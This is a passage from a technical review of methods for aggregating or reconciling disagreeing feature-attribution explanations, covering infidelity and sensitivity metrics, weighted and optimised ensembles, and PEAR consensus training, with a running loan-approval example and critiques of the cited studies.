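For explanations of single predictions, neighbourhood alignment did at least as well as the plain average rank on seven of the eight datasets. But the predictor with no feature weights did at least as well as neighbourhood alignment on six of the eight. The differences are also small. On the Cleveland heart disease data, accuracy was 0.60 with neighbourhood alignment and 0.53 with the average rank. All the accuracies in the table row for that dataset are multiples of 1/30, which suggests a test set of 30 patients and a difference of two correct predictions.

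Even a clear win would not show that the explanation is faithful to the neural network. Like the synthetic tests of Banegas-Luna and colleagues, this test scores explanations higher when they fit the data, whether or not they fit the network. If account age predicts repayment well but the bank's model does not use it, a faithful explanation gives account age a score of zero, and the predictor loses a useful feature.

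As printed, the formulas would also make the most important feature count least towards the distance, because it has rank 1. Pirie and colleagues do not describe reversing the ranks before the test.

Xu and colleagues had more success with a stricter approach that drops some methods altogether. They kept only the top few explanations, and chose the number so that the distances between the individual rankings and the combined one followed the distribution that voting theory assumes. In their patch-masking test, where a lower score is better, filtering improved the Borda count from 0.35 to 0.31 on ImageNet and from 0.51 to 0.49 on skin lesions, beating the best single method on both. On ImageNet, however, the best single method did better on a measure of changed predictions, at 0.34 against their 0.37. Still, they tested the explanations on the network itself, so their result is better evidence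 of faithfulness than the nearest-neighbour test.

### Infidelity and sensitivity

Weighting methods by quality requires a way to measure quality. Much of this work uses two metrics from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of changing the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

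Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and $f(x)-f(x-I)$ is the actual change. Lower infidelity is better. In a common variant, $I$ has ones for the features to remove and zeros for the rest, so the predicted change is the sum of the removed features' scores.

The best explanation depends on which changes the analyst tests. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time. When the changes affect subsets of features drawn from a particular distribution, the optimal scores multiplied by the feature values are the Shapley values.

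Sensitivity measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Average sensitivity is the mean distance between the attributions $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x+\varepsilon)$ over small random changes $\varepsilon$, and max-sensitivity is the largest such distance. Lower values mean greater robustness.

A method that gave every applicant the same list would have a sensitivity of zero, but Yeh and colleagues call such an explanation vacuous. They still found that moderate smoothing, which averages the attributions of nearby inputs, usually improved both sensitivity and infidelity. Sensitivity is therefore useful for reducing noise in a given method but a poor basis for choosing between methods.

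In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) compared six methods on a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records. SHAP was the most stable, with an average sensitivity of 0.005, and DeepLIFT the least, at 0.111. To measure faithfulness, they set random groups of ten features to zero and correlated the sum of the features' attribution scores with the change in output. DeepLIFT had the highest correlation, 0.84, and SHAP the lowest, 0.31. SHAP also came last when they replaced the features with their average values. On this network, weights based on stability would have favoured the method that did worst on faithfulness.

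### Combining for stability or simplicity

Two years after AGREE, Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* replaced its agreement weights with robustness weights. Pirie argued that agreement captured robustness only indirectly and so was a less reliable guide to quality. The new version creates altered inputs on a path from the original case towards another case of the same class near the decision boundary, then checks whether the explanations change in step with the inputs. These altered inputs were more realistic than inputs with random noise, but the robustness-weighted average and the plain mean performed similarly on infidelity.

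Bhatt and colleagues studied weighted averages of two methods and proved that

$$\mu(\omega\phi^{(1)}+(1-\omega)\phi^{(2)})\le\omega\,\mu(\phi^{(1)})+(1-\omega)\,\mu(\phi^{(2)}),$$

where $\mu$ is average sensitivity. They conclude that the combination is at most as sensitive as either method alone, but the formula does not imply that. If the two methods have sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.6, it guarantees only that the equal-weight average is no higher than 0.4. Optimised weights can guarantee 0.2, because they can always put everything on the more stable method.

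Bhatt and colleagues also combined explanations to make them simpler. They measure complexity by entropy, which is zero when one feature has all the importance and highest when all features have equal importance. Averaging tends to raise entropy. In the loan example, it is 1.14 for A, 1.26 for B and 1.06 for C, but 1.31 for their mean magnitudes, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore search between the methods' explanations for a simpler one. For one image of a handwritten digit, this reduced complexity from 3.69 for the best single method to 3.21. A simpler explanation is easier to read, but they did not test whether it was still faithful.

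Their third proposal, AVA, explains a case by averaging the SHAP values of its nearest neighbours in the training data, giving closer neighbours more weight. Average sensitivity fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on the Adult income data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on the hospital data. This is unsurprising, because similar applicants share many neighbours. But an applicant with an unusual history of late payments could get an explanation that describes people without one. Bhatt and colleagues report no faithfulness results for AVA.

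### A weighted vote on several metrics

If stability and faithfulness favour different methods, one option is to score each method on both. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) scored LIME, SHAP and Anchor on faithfulness, stability and complexity for each prediction, using random forests on five datasets. Anchor finds a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, and they converted these rules into importance scores.

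They then turned the scores into weights with TOPSIS, a technique from decision theory. TOPSIS constructs an ideal method with the best score on every metric and a worst one with the lowest. If $S_j^+$ is method $j$'s distance from the ideal and $S_j^-$ its distance from the worst, its weight is

$$\frac{S_j^-}{S_j^+ + S_j^-}.$$

Finally, each method gives a feature $1/r^2$ points for rank $r$, multiplied by the method's weight.

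For the loan, suppose A scores 0.4 on faithfulness and 0.9 on stability, B scores 0.5 on both, and C scores 0.8 on faithfulness and 0.4 on stability. The ideal is (0.8, 0.9) and the worst is (0.4, 0.4), which gives weights of 0.56 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.44 for C. Income ranks first with 0.66 points, followed by late payments with 0.52 and debt with 0.47. With equal weights, debt would have ranked first. A gets more weight than C because it is more stable, although C is twice as faithful.

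This table shows the average faithfulness rank among the four explanations, where 1 is the best:

| Dataset | Combination | Anchor | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Taiwan credit | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Breast cancer | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Student depression | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted the combination to never rank last on any metric, but on PAKDD2010 it shared last place for faithfulness. SHAP had the best average rank for stability on all five datasets. The evidence is thin, as the study used only ten predictions per dataset (five for student depression) and found no statistically significant differences in faithfulness on the credit datasets.

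The complexity metric is also questionable because it depends only on the set of ranks. Without ties, every method ranks four features 1, 2, 3 and 4, so an explanation that puts 97% of the importance on late payments gets the same complexity score as one that spreads it almost evenly. Only ties can change the score, so a third of the criteria mostly measure how often a method gives features equal ranks.

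### Optimising the weights for each prediction

Decker and colleagues choose weights separately for each prediction to give the combined explanation the best score on a metric. Mahlau and Nolde (2022) had a similar aim two years earlier in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, where they combined image explanations to reflect the model's decision better. Decker and colleagues added a fast way to find the best weights and a mathematical analysis of the gain.

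Their analysis starts from a decomposition much like Rieger and Hansen's. For infidelity, it takes the form

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^\omega)=\sum_j\omega_j\,\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^{(j)})-\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\sum_j\omega_j\big(I^\top(\phi^{(j)}-\phi^\omega)\big)^2\Big].$$

As in Rieger and Hansen's version, the combined explanation's error is the average error of the individual explanations minus their spread. But they measured error against an unknown true explanation, while this version uses measured changes in the model's output.

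Suppose that removing late payments changes the loan model's output by 0.60. Using magnitudes, A predicts a change of 0.15, B 0.10 and C 0.60. Their squared errors are 0.2025, 0.25 and 0, for an average of 0.151. The equal-weight explanation predicts a change of 0.283. Its squared error is 0.100, which is the average error minus the spread of 0.051. This is better than the methods' average but much worse than C's error.

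With this one test, the best solution is to give C all the weight. A mixture can win when the methods make different mistakes. Suppose that removing income changes the output by 0.50, which A predicts exactly:

| Explanation | Late payments | Income | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| A | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.101 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.156 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.061 |
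| Equal weights | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.070 |
| 38% A, 62% C | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.038 |

The last row uses the best possible weights. The resulting average beats C, unlike the equal-weight average, and makes late payments the most important feature instead of debt.

To find these weights, let $e_j$ be method $j$'s predicted change minus the actual change. Because the weights sum to 1, the combined explanation's error is $\sum_j\omega_je_j$, and its average squared error is

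$$\sum_j\sum_k\omega_j\omega_k\,\mathbb{E}[e_je_k].$$

Minimising this expression over the allowed weights is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. The products $e_je_k$ determine which methods combine well. A and C never err on the same test, so their product is zero. B underestimates both changes, repeating the errors of A and C, so it gets no weight.

The same approach works for average sensitivity if $e_j$ is the change in method $j$'s attribution when the input changes slightly. An analyst can also minimise the sum of infidelity and sensitivity, which Decker and colleagues recommend as the default.

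They first take the absolute value of every attribution, which suits image classification better than loan decisions. Removing part of a dog usually lowers the score for "dog", so positive attributions can predict the change. In the loan example, removing income lowers the chance of approval and removing late payments raises it, and attributions without negative values cannot predict both. A bank should therefore keep the signs, which the quadratic program allows.

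### What the guarantees cover

The optimised weights can never do worse than the best single method on the tests used to choose them, because giving that method all the weight is one of the options. They could still do worse on new tests. Decker and colleagues prove that with $k$ methods, $m$ tests and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the extra error compared with the ideal weights is at most

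$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Four times as many tests halve the bound. Adding methods barely raises it, since $k$ appears only inside a logarithm.

But the bound is uninformative at the 50 tests Decker and colleagues used. For seven methods and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.79. Their proof sets $C$ to at least five times the largest possible squared error, so the bound is almost four times that maximum. They would need more than 770 tests to make it informative. The evidence that the weights carry over to new tests comes from their experiments, which evaluated every explanation on 200 fresh tests.

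An analyst could also optimise the attribution directly instead of combining existing methods. Yeh and colleagues derive a formula for the explanation with the lowest infidelity, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) optimises the feature ranking for a metric based on adding and removing features. Combining seven methods needs far fewer tests, because it requires only seven weights rather than a score for each of an image's tens of thousands of pixels, but it cannot reveal anything that all seven methods miss.

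### Results on ImageNet

Decker and colleagues combined seven methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, on 500 ImageNet pictures. To measure infidelity, they blurred a random 20% of each picture. These are the results, where lower is better:

| Explanation | DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | DeiT | SwinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 2.604 | 2.916 | 0.478 | 0.385 | 0.367 |
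| Plain mean | 2.661 | 2.928 | 0.479 | 0.449 | 0.377 |
| Weights for robustness | 2.678 | 2.956 | 0.483 | 0.407 | 0.366 |
| Weights for both | 2.514 | 2.729 | 0.467 | 0.339 | 0.341 |
| Weights for faithfulness | 2.390 | 2.595 | 0.443 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

Weights optimised for faithfulness reduced infidelity on every network, by 7–13% compared with that network's best single method and by 8–25% compared with the plain mean. The explanations were still far from perfect. On ResNet18, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose only from 0.459 for SmoothGrad, the best single method, to 0.481.

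No method received most of the weight in every case. For most methods, the weights ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 between pictures, and the methods with the highest weights differed between networks. This supports choosing weights for each prediction instead of fixing them once.

The gains also carried over to some related tests. With a different set of methods on ResNet18, the faithfulness weights still had the lowest infidelity when Decker and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros instead of blurring them. The faithfulness weights did less well on a test that removes the most important pixels first and records how far the network's confidence falls, where a larger fall is better. Averaged over nine removal levels, confidence fell by 9.50 with the faithfulness weights, 9.57 with the plain mean and 9.84 with VarGrad, the best single method. The robustness weights did best, at 10.37.

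The proof behind the phrase "provably better explanations" in their paper's title covers only the metric that the analyst optimises. A different explanation can score higher on another faithfulness metric. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two such metrics rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The computing time depends on the metric. Choosing weights for faithfulness on ResNet18 took 0.75 seconds per picture on a graphics card, because the methods run once and only the network has to process the altered pictures. Choosing them for robustness took 7.5 seconds, because every method also has to run on every altered picture.

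### Guided Backpropagation and the sanity checks

Optimising for robustness favours any method whose output barely changes, whatever the reason. If the bank added a method that returned the same list for every applicant, the quadratic program would give it all the weight.

Guided Backpropagation comes close to this on images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the explanations. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation stayed the same even after every layer had been randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. An explanation that is the same for a trained and a random network cannot show what the trained network learned.

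In Decker and colleagues' robustness experiment, Guided Backpropagation was the most stable single method on three of the five networks and probably received much of the weight. When they added methods one at a time on ResNet18, adding Guided Backpropagation to DeepLIFT and VarGrad lowered average sensitivity from 0.52 to 0.43. Four more methods lowered it only to 0.41.

A faithfulness metric does not reliably detect the problem. In the same sequence, with weights chosen for faithfulness, adding Guided Backpropagation lowered infidelity from 2.69 to 2.46, and adding the next four methods lowered it only to 2.43. Guided Backpropagation also beat the other single methods on ResNet18 when Decker and colleagues removed the top 10% of pixels. This is probably because edges often outline the object in the picture, so removing them affects almost any competent classifier. An edge map can therefore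 predict the effect of removing pixels without depending on what the network being explained has learned. This problem does not affect the infidelity results in the table above, because Guided Backpropagation was not among the seven methods.

Taking absolute values may hide a similar weakness in other methods. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers of a network, the signed rankings from Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input soon lost all correlation with the originals, but the rankings by magnitude stayed much more similar. Dropping the signs therefore removes much of the information in these explanations that depends on the network's training.

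Decker and colleagues suggest that their framework could include a randomisation check as another metric, which would reward explanations for changing when the network's weights do. They did not test this. Rewarding change means subtracting a squared distance, so the optimisation problem may no longer be convex and the solver may miss the best method weights. It is simpler to run the randomisation check first, drop the methods that fail it, and optimise the method weights for the rest.

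## Training a model so that attribution methods agree

Consensus training adds a term to the training loss that rewards agreement between attribution methods. This changes the model itself, whereas averaging and weighting only combine the conflicting attributions of an existing model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach as PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). It suits a bank that is still building its credit model, but not an auditor who receives a finished one.

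### The PEAR loss

For each applicant in the training data, PEAR first computes the ordinary task loss, here cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true outcome. It then runs two attribution methods, $E_1$ and $E_2$, on the same applicant and compares their scores in two ways. Pearson's correlation $p$ compares the raw scores, and Spearman's correlation $s$ compares the ranks of their magnitudes. The total loss is

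$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

Both weights lie between 0 and 1. A higher $\lambda$ gives agreement more weight relative to accuracy, and a higher $\mu$ gives ranks more weight relative to raw scores.

Schwarzschild and colleagues print a plus sign where the formula above has a minus. Training minimises the loss, so a plus sign would reward disagreement. Agreement rose in their experiments, so their code presumably subtracts the correlations or does something equivalent, such as adding one minus the combined correlation. Anyone who trains with their *PEAR* package can check the sign by confirming that agreement rises with $\lambda$. The printed correlation formulas also mistakenly subtract the averages only in the numerator and not in the denominator, so two identical rankings of four features would score 0.17 instead of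 1.

The loss uses correlations because attribution methods produce scores on different scales. The mean squared difference would penalise two methods whose scores differed only in scale. Schwarzschild and colleagues combine Pearson's and Spearman's correlations because each can be high even when the attributions differ. Pearson's can be close to 1 when many small scores are in a different order, and Spearman's can be 1 when the signs are opposite.

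Suppose the loss penalizes disagreement between two of the three methods in the loan example, with $\mu$ set to 0.75, the value Schwarzschild and colleagues used in most experiments. The penalty in the last column is one minus the combined correlation.

| Pair | Spearman | Pearson | Combined | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
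| B and C | −0.20 | 0.29 | −0.08 | 1.08 |
| A and A with every sign reversed | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A and C have the same sign on every feature, but they get a higher penalty than A and B, which have opposite signs on late payments. The two explanations in the last row are exact opposites on every feature, yet they also get a lower penalty than A and C, because Spearman's correlation ignores signs and has three quarters of the weight. With $\mu$ below about 0.68, the opposites would get the higher penalty. A bank that has to tell applicants which facts counted against them therefore has a reason to use a lower $\mu$.

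The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the network can give up for agreement. Suppose that the network gives this applicant's true outcome a probability of 0.80, and that training could bring A and C into perfect agreement. The total loss would then fall as long as the probability stayed above 0.64 with $\lambda$ at 0.25, or above 0.41 with $\lambda$ at 0.5. In the second case, training could lower the loss by turning a correct prediction into a wrong one. In practice, the loss averages over many applicants, and the network can often improve agreement without giving up so much accuracy.

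### Which methods can go into the loss

Training a neural network requires computing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, so the attributions from both methods have to change smoothly with the weights. Those from gradient methods do, but standard implementations of LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box and do not compute how their attributions change with its weights. PEAR also cannot train tree ensembles, which many banks use for tabular data.

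Ranks cause a similar problem. In C's list, debt has a magnitude of 0.20 and income 0.15. Raising income to 0.19 doesn't change their ranks, but raising it to 0.21 swaps them. Because the ranks stay constant between swaps, they don't indicate which way training should move the scores. Schwarzschild and colleagues replace the exact ranks with soft ranks, which can be fractional and change smoothly. Debt and income might get soft ranks of 2.3 and 2.7 instead of 2 and 3, and these would move closer together as the scores did.

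For $E_1$ and $E_2$, Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which they describe as the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The usual formula also multiplies that average by $x_i - x'_i$, the feature's distance from the baseline. With this multiplication, the two methods can rank features differently even for a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues appear to have left it out, because the two methods put 87% of feature pairs in the same order on their California Housing data before consensus training, whereas Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between them on COMPAS. Using PEAR with the usual version of Integrated Gradients therefore means training for a different objective.

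### Why the loss pushes the model towards a straight line

The simplest way for a network to make the plain gradient at every input match the average gradient along the path is to have the same gradient everywhere, which makes the model linear.

In the bank's model described earlier, the score rises by a total of 0.5 as income goes from zero to $50,000, then stays flat. For an applicant who earns $80,000, the plain gradient of income is zero, but the average gradient from a baseline of zero income is 0.0625 per $10,000. If other features have gradients between these two values, the methods rank income differently. Training could remove the conflict by replacing the bent curve with a straight line that rises by 0.0625 per $10,000. The applicant who earns $80,000 would still get 0.5 from income, but an applicant who earns $50,000 would drop from 0.5 to 0.31 and might lose the loan.

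Perfect agreement doesn't require a linear model, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The features' gradients only need to stay in the same proportions along the path. For example, a model could add twice the income to the account age, then apply any rising curve to the total. The income gradient would always be twice the account-age gradient, however much the curve bent, and the two methods would correlate perfectly. The loss discourages changes in the features' relative importance from one point to another, which interactions also produce.

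### How much agreement rose

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on three datasets with two balanced classes. Bank Marketing has six features and 7,933 training rows, California Housing has seven features and 15,475 rows, and Electricity has seven features and 28,855 rows. They used test rows to compare the same six attribution methods that Krishna and colleagues had compared.

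On California Housing, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Seven features form 21 pairs, so the two methods went from ordering about 18 pairs the same way to about 20. This shows that the training worked on new data, but the two methods disagreed little to begin with.

The gain for SmoothGrad and LIME is more important, because neither method was used in the loss. Their agreement rose from 56% to 79% of feature pairs. Two random rankings would agree on 50%, so the methods went from almost unrelated to mostly similar. Schwarzschild and colleagues report improvements for all pairs of methods and on all six agreement metrics, and agreement between LIME and SHAP rose with $\lambda$ on all three datasets. This is good evidence that PEAR changes the network in a way that affects attribution methods in general,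 at least for small networks with six or seven features. They trained with only one pair of methods, so it is unclear whether training with another pair would improve agreement between other methods as much.

### The cost in accuracy

Schwarzschild and colleagues set a minimum standard for accuracy. A network that does no better than logistic regression has no advantage over it, since the linear model is easier to explain. These are the average test accuracies with $\mu$ at 0.75:

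| Dataset | Logistic regression | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

The loss in accuracy at $\lambda = 0.5$ ranges from almost nothing on Bank Marketing to 1.7 percentage points on California Housing, or about 88 more wrong predictions among the 5,159 test rows. The network's advantage over logistic regression on California Housing was only 3.3 points, so consensus training removed about half of it, on the same dataset that showed the gains from 87% to 96% and from 56% to 79%. On Electricity, it removed about 15% of the network's advantage.

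Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that their models stay more accurate than the linear baseline even at high values of $\lambda$. This holds for every value in the table, but with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\mu$ at 0, which leaves only Pearson's correlation, accuracy on California Housing was 80.3%, below logistic regression. They chose 0.75 for $\mu$ after a coarse search and found that the best value varied with the dataset and the agreement metric. A bank would therefore have to tune both weights on its own data and compare each result with a linear model.

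A team that trains a model for agreement should also compare it with boosted trees. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that XGBoost, a package for training boosted trees, produces accurate models on many tabular datasets, with strong agreement between attribution methods. PEAR networks reached higher agreement only in some cases.

### The test with random features

A network could in principle satisfy the loss by making every attribution method return the same uninformative list. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones that could not help with prediction, and retrained the networks. They then counted how often at least one random feature appeared in a method's top five. A random ranking would put one there about 99% of the time. The table shows the percentages without consensus training and with $\lambda$ at 0.5:

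| Method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Plain gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient×Input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

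The percentage fell in 12 of the 18 cases, including LIME on Electricity. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that consensus training does not corrupt the explanations. The results rule out the worst case, in which the methods agree on noise. But on California Housing, the percentage rose for five of the six methods and more than doubled for SHAP.

The test cannot show why SHAP listed the random features. The retrained network may have come to rely on them, in which case SHAP's ranking would be accurate, or SHAP may have become less accurate. The test also checks only whether real features rank above random ones. Two methods could agree on the wrong order of income, debt and late payments and still pass, as long as they ranked all three above the random features.

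### The linearity checks

To test whether PEAR makes networks more linear, Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted the network's logit, its raw output before conversion to a probability, on planes that each passed through three random test points. As $\lambda$ rose, the contour lines often became straighter, like those of a linear model. They also fitted a linear regression to the logits on ten such planes, and on the Electricity dataset its average error fell as $\lambda$ rose.

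Next they asked whether linearity alone would produce agreement. They trained networks without the consensus term but with increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The error of the linear fit fell by a similar amount, but agreement between the methods hardly improved, so they conclude that linearity is not enough.

The weight-decay result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the error is in logit units. If weight decay halved every logit, the error would also halve, but the surface would be just as curved relative to its height. Every gradient would halve too, and the correlations between methods would not change. Shrinkage alone could therefore produce the pattern Schwarzschild and colleagues found. Dividing the error by the range of the logits would separate shrinking from straightening. The contour plots are better evidence that PEAR straightens the surface, because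 shrinking does not change the shape of contours. However, the plots cover only a few planes.

The conclusion is still probably right, because methods can conflict even on an exactly linear model. Suppose a linear model has weights of 1.2 and 1 on two features, and an applicant's values are 0.5 and 2 away from the baseline. The plain gradient ranks the first feature higher. The Shapley values relative to that baseline are 0.6 and 2, so they rank the second higher. If the weights were 10 and 1, the Shapley values would be 5 and 2, and both methods would rank the first feature higher. PEAR may therefore raise agreement partly by widening the gaps between features, so that differences between methods no longer change the ranking. This would help explain why the gains extend to methods not included in the loss, but Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test it.

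### The objection that the model has changed

The main objection to PEAR is that it replaces the model on which the attribution methods disagreed, leaving the original conflict unresolved. If A and C disagreed about why the bank rejected an applicant last year, their agreement on a retrained network cannot resolve that disagreement, because the original network made the decision.

Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that they are changing the model. They want practitioners to control the amount of disagreement when they build a model, instead of being surprised by it later. They argue that agreement can serve as a sanity check, and that the choice of attribution method matters less when the methods agree. They don't claim that agreement in itself makes a model more interpretable.

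The reply works for future decisions. A bank that deploys the retrained network and explains that same network is not misdescribing anything, and choosing $\lambda$ is a design decision, like choosing the network's size. The argument about sanity checks is less convincing, because agreement between two methods is some evidence for their explanations, but much weaker evidence when the network was trained to produce it. Pairs of methods that the loss does not include, such as LIME and SHAP, remain more useful as a check.

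The two networks may also treat applicants differently despite their similar accuracy. On California Housing, the error rates were 15.1% without consensus training and 16.8% with $\lambda$ at 0.5. The networks would differ on only 1.7% of the test rows if the retrained one repeated all the old mistakes and added a few, but on 32% if they had no mistakes in common. Schwarzschild and colleagues compare accuracies, not individual predictions, so the true figure could be anywhere in that range. Even if the predictions were identical, the attributions might differ, as they do for the models examined in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026).

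Training can also have the opposite problem and change the attributions much more than the decisions. Gradients measure the slope of a network's function at a point, and the slopes can change considerably while the outputs barely move. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) reports signs of this with losses that push gradients towards the labelled object in a picture. The share of attribution on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without misleading cues rose by at most 1.6. The losses also affected LIME and SHAP less than they affected gradient methods. Because they reward a match with human labels rather than agreement between methods, the result is a reason to test PEAR for the same problem but isn't evidence that PEAR has it.

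*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument for changing the model. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. The paper proves that a gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function could bend sharply right next to the applicant's input. The gradient becomes informative if the function is known to have small gradients and low curvature.

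For example, suppose the gradient of the score with respect to income is +0.10 per $10,000. From this alone, an applicant can't tell how much a $20,000 raise would change the score. If the bank can guarantee that the slope changes by at most 0.02 with each further $10,000 of income, the raise will add between 0.16 and 0.24. A simpler model would then make the explanation more useful, although it is a different model from the original.

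PEAR does not provide such a guarantee. It rewards agreement on average over the training data, so the network's output can still curve sharply near some applicants even when the correlation is high. A bank would have to establish a limit on the curvature separately. Another option that Günther and colleagues describe is to leave the model unchanged and report an explanation with a guarantee that it holds throughout a region around the applicant.

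A bank considering PEAR can answer some of these questions with little extra work. It can train networks with and without the consensus term and count the applicants whose decisions change. It can also measure agreement between a pair of attribution methods that was not in the loss. If many decisions change, the bank is choosing between two lending policies and should compare them as policies before considering how well their explanations agree.

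### Work since 2023

No independent replication of PEAR seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the evidence for it still comes from one team's tests on three small tabular datasets. Schwarzschild and colleagues left open whether people make better judgments about models trained this way. Later studies have used related losses for other purposes. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), for example, trains a small text model so that its Integrated Gradients scores match scores from an outside source.

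Other losses encourage a single attribution method to give consistent explanations. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested a loss that trains a brain-scan classifier so that its heatmap moves with the image. For example, flipping the scan should also flip the heatmap. The heatmaps overlapped more with the tumours, but results on three faithfulness metrics were mixed.

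*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) compares a self-consistency loss with a correction applied after training, using graph neural networks. The loss often produced better explanations, but it required retraining, and two of the architectures needed an additional penalty to stay stable. The choice between PEAR and an aggregation method involves a similar trade-off, though no published study seems to have compared them on the same data.

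## Other ways to obtain models whose explanations agree

Consensus training rewards agreement directly, so the agreement it produces is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. Jukić and colleagues instead raised agreement by using penalties that do not involve any attribution method. The EXAGREE framework searches many equally accurate models for one with the desired explanation.

### Keeping words apart inside a network

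Jukić and colleagues suspected that attribution methods conflict on text because the network mixes information from different words. A text classifier turns each word $t$ into a list of numbers, its embedding $e_t$. It then adds information from the surrounding words to get a hidden state $h_t$, and predicts from all the hidden states. If the hidden states in a sentence are nearly identical, each one describes the whole sentence more than its own word. The words may then be hard to distinguish for methods that trace importance back to them.

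Jukić and colleagues tested two penalties on such blending. Both came from earlier work on making attention weights, which set how much each word's hidden state counts, more faithful as explanations. The first penalty, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between the $T$ hidden states and their mean $\bar h$:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t,\bar h).$$

Two nearly parallel hidden states, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), have a conicity of 0.995, while the perpendicular states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have one of 0.71. Adding conicity to the training loss pushes the hidden states apart.

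The second penalty, tying, keeps each hidden state close to its own word's embedding:

$$\text{tying} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2.$$

Different words have different embeddings, so tying also keeps their hidden states apart. Too much tying would stop the network from using context. In "not good", the hidden state of "good" has to move away from its embedding to reflect the "not". At the extreme, the network would treat a sentence as a collection of separate words. This may partly explain why tying raises agreement, since many attribution methods agree on models without interactions, but Jukić and colleagues did not test this.

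The tying and conicity penalties both require a separate hidden state for every input feature. An ordinary network for tabular data mixes features such as income and debt in its first layer, so a bank would have to change the network's design to use either penalty.

### How much tying and conicity helped

Jukić and colleagues trained an LSTM (a recurrent network) and DistilBERT on four two-class text datasets. They compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP-based variant of each. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over all pairs of methods, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

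| Network and dataset | r, no penalty | r, conicity | r, tying | F1, no penalty | F1, conicity | F1, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
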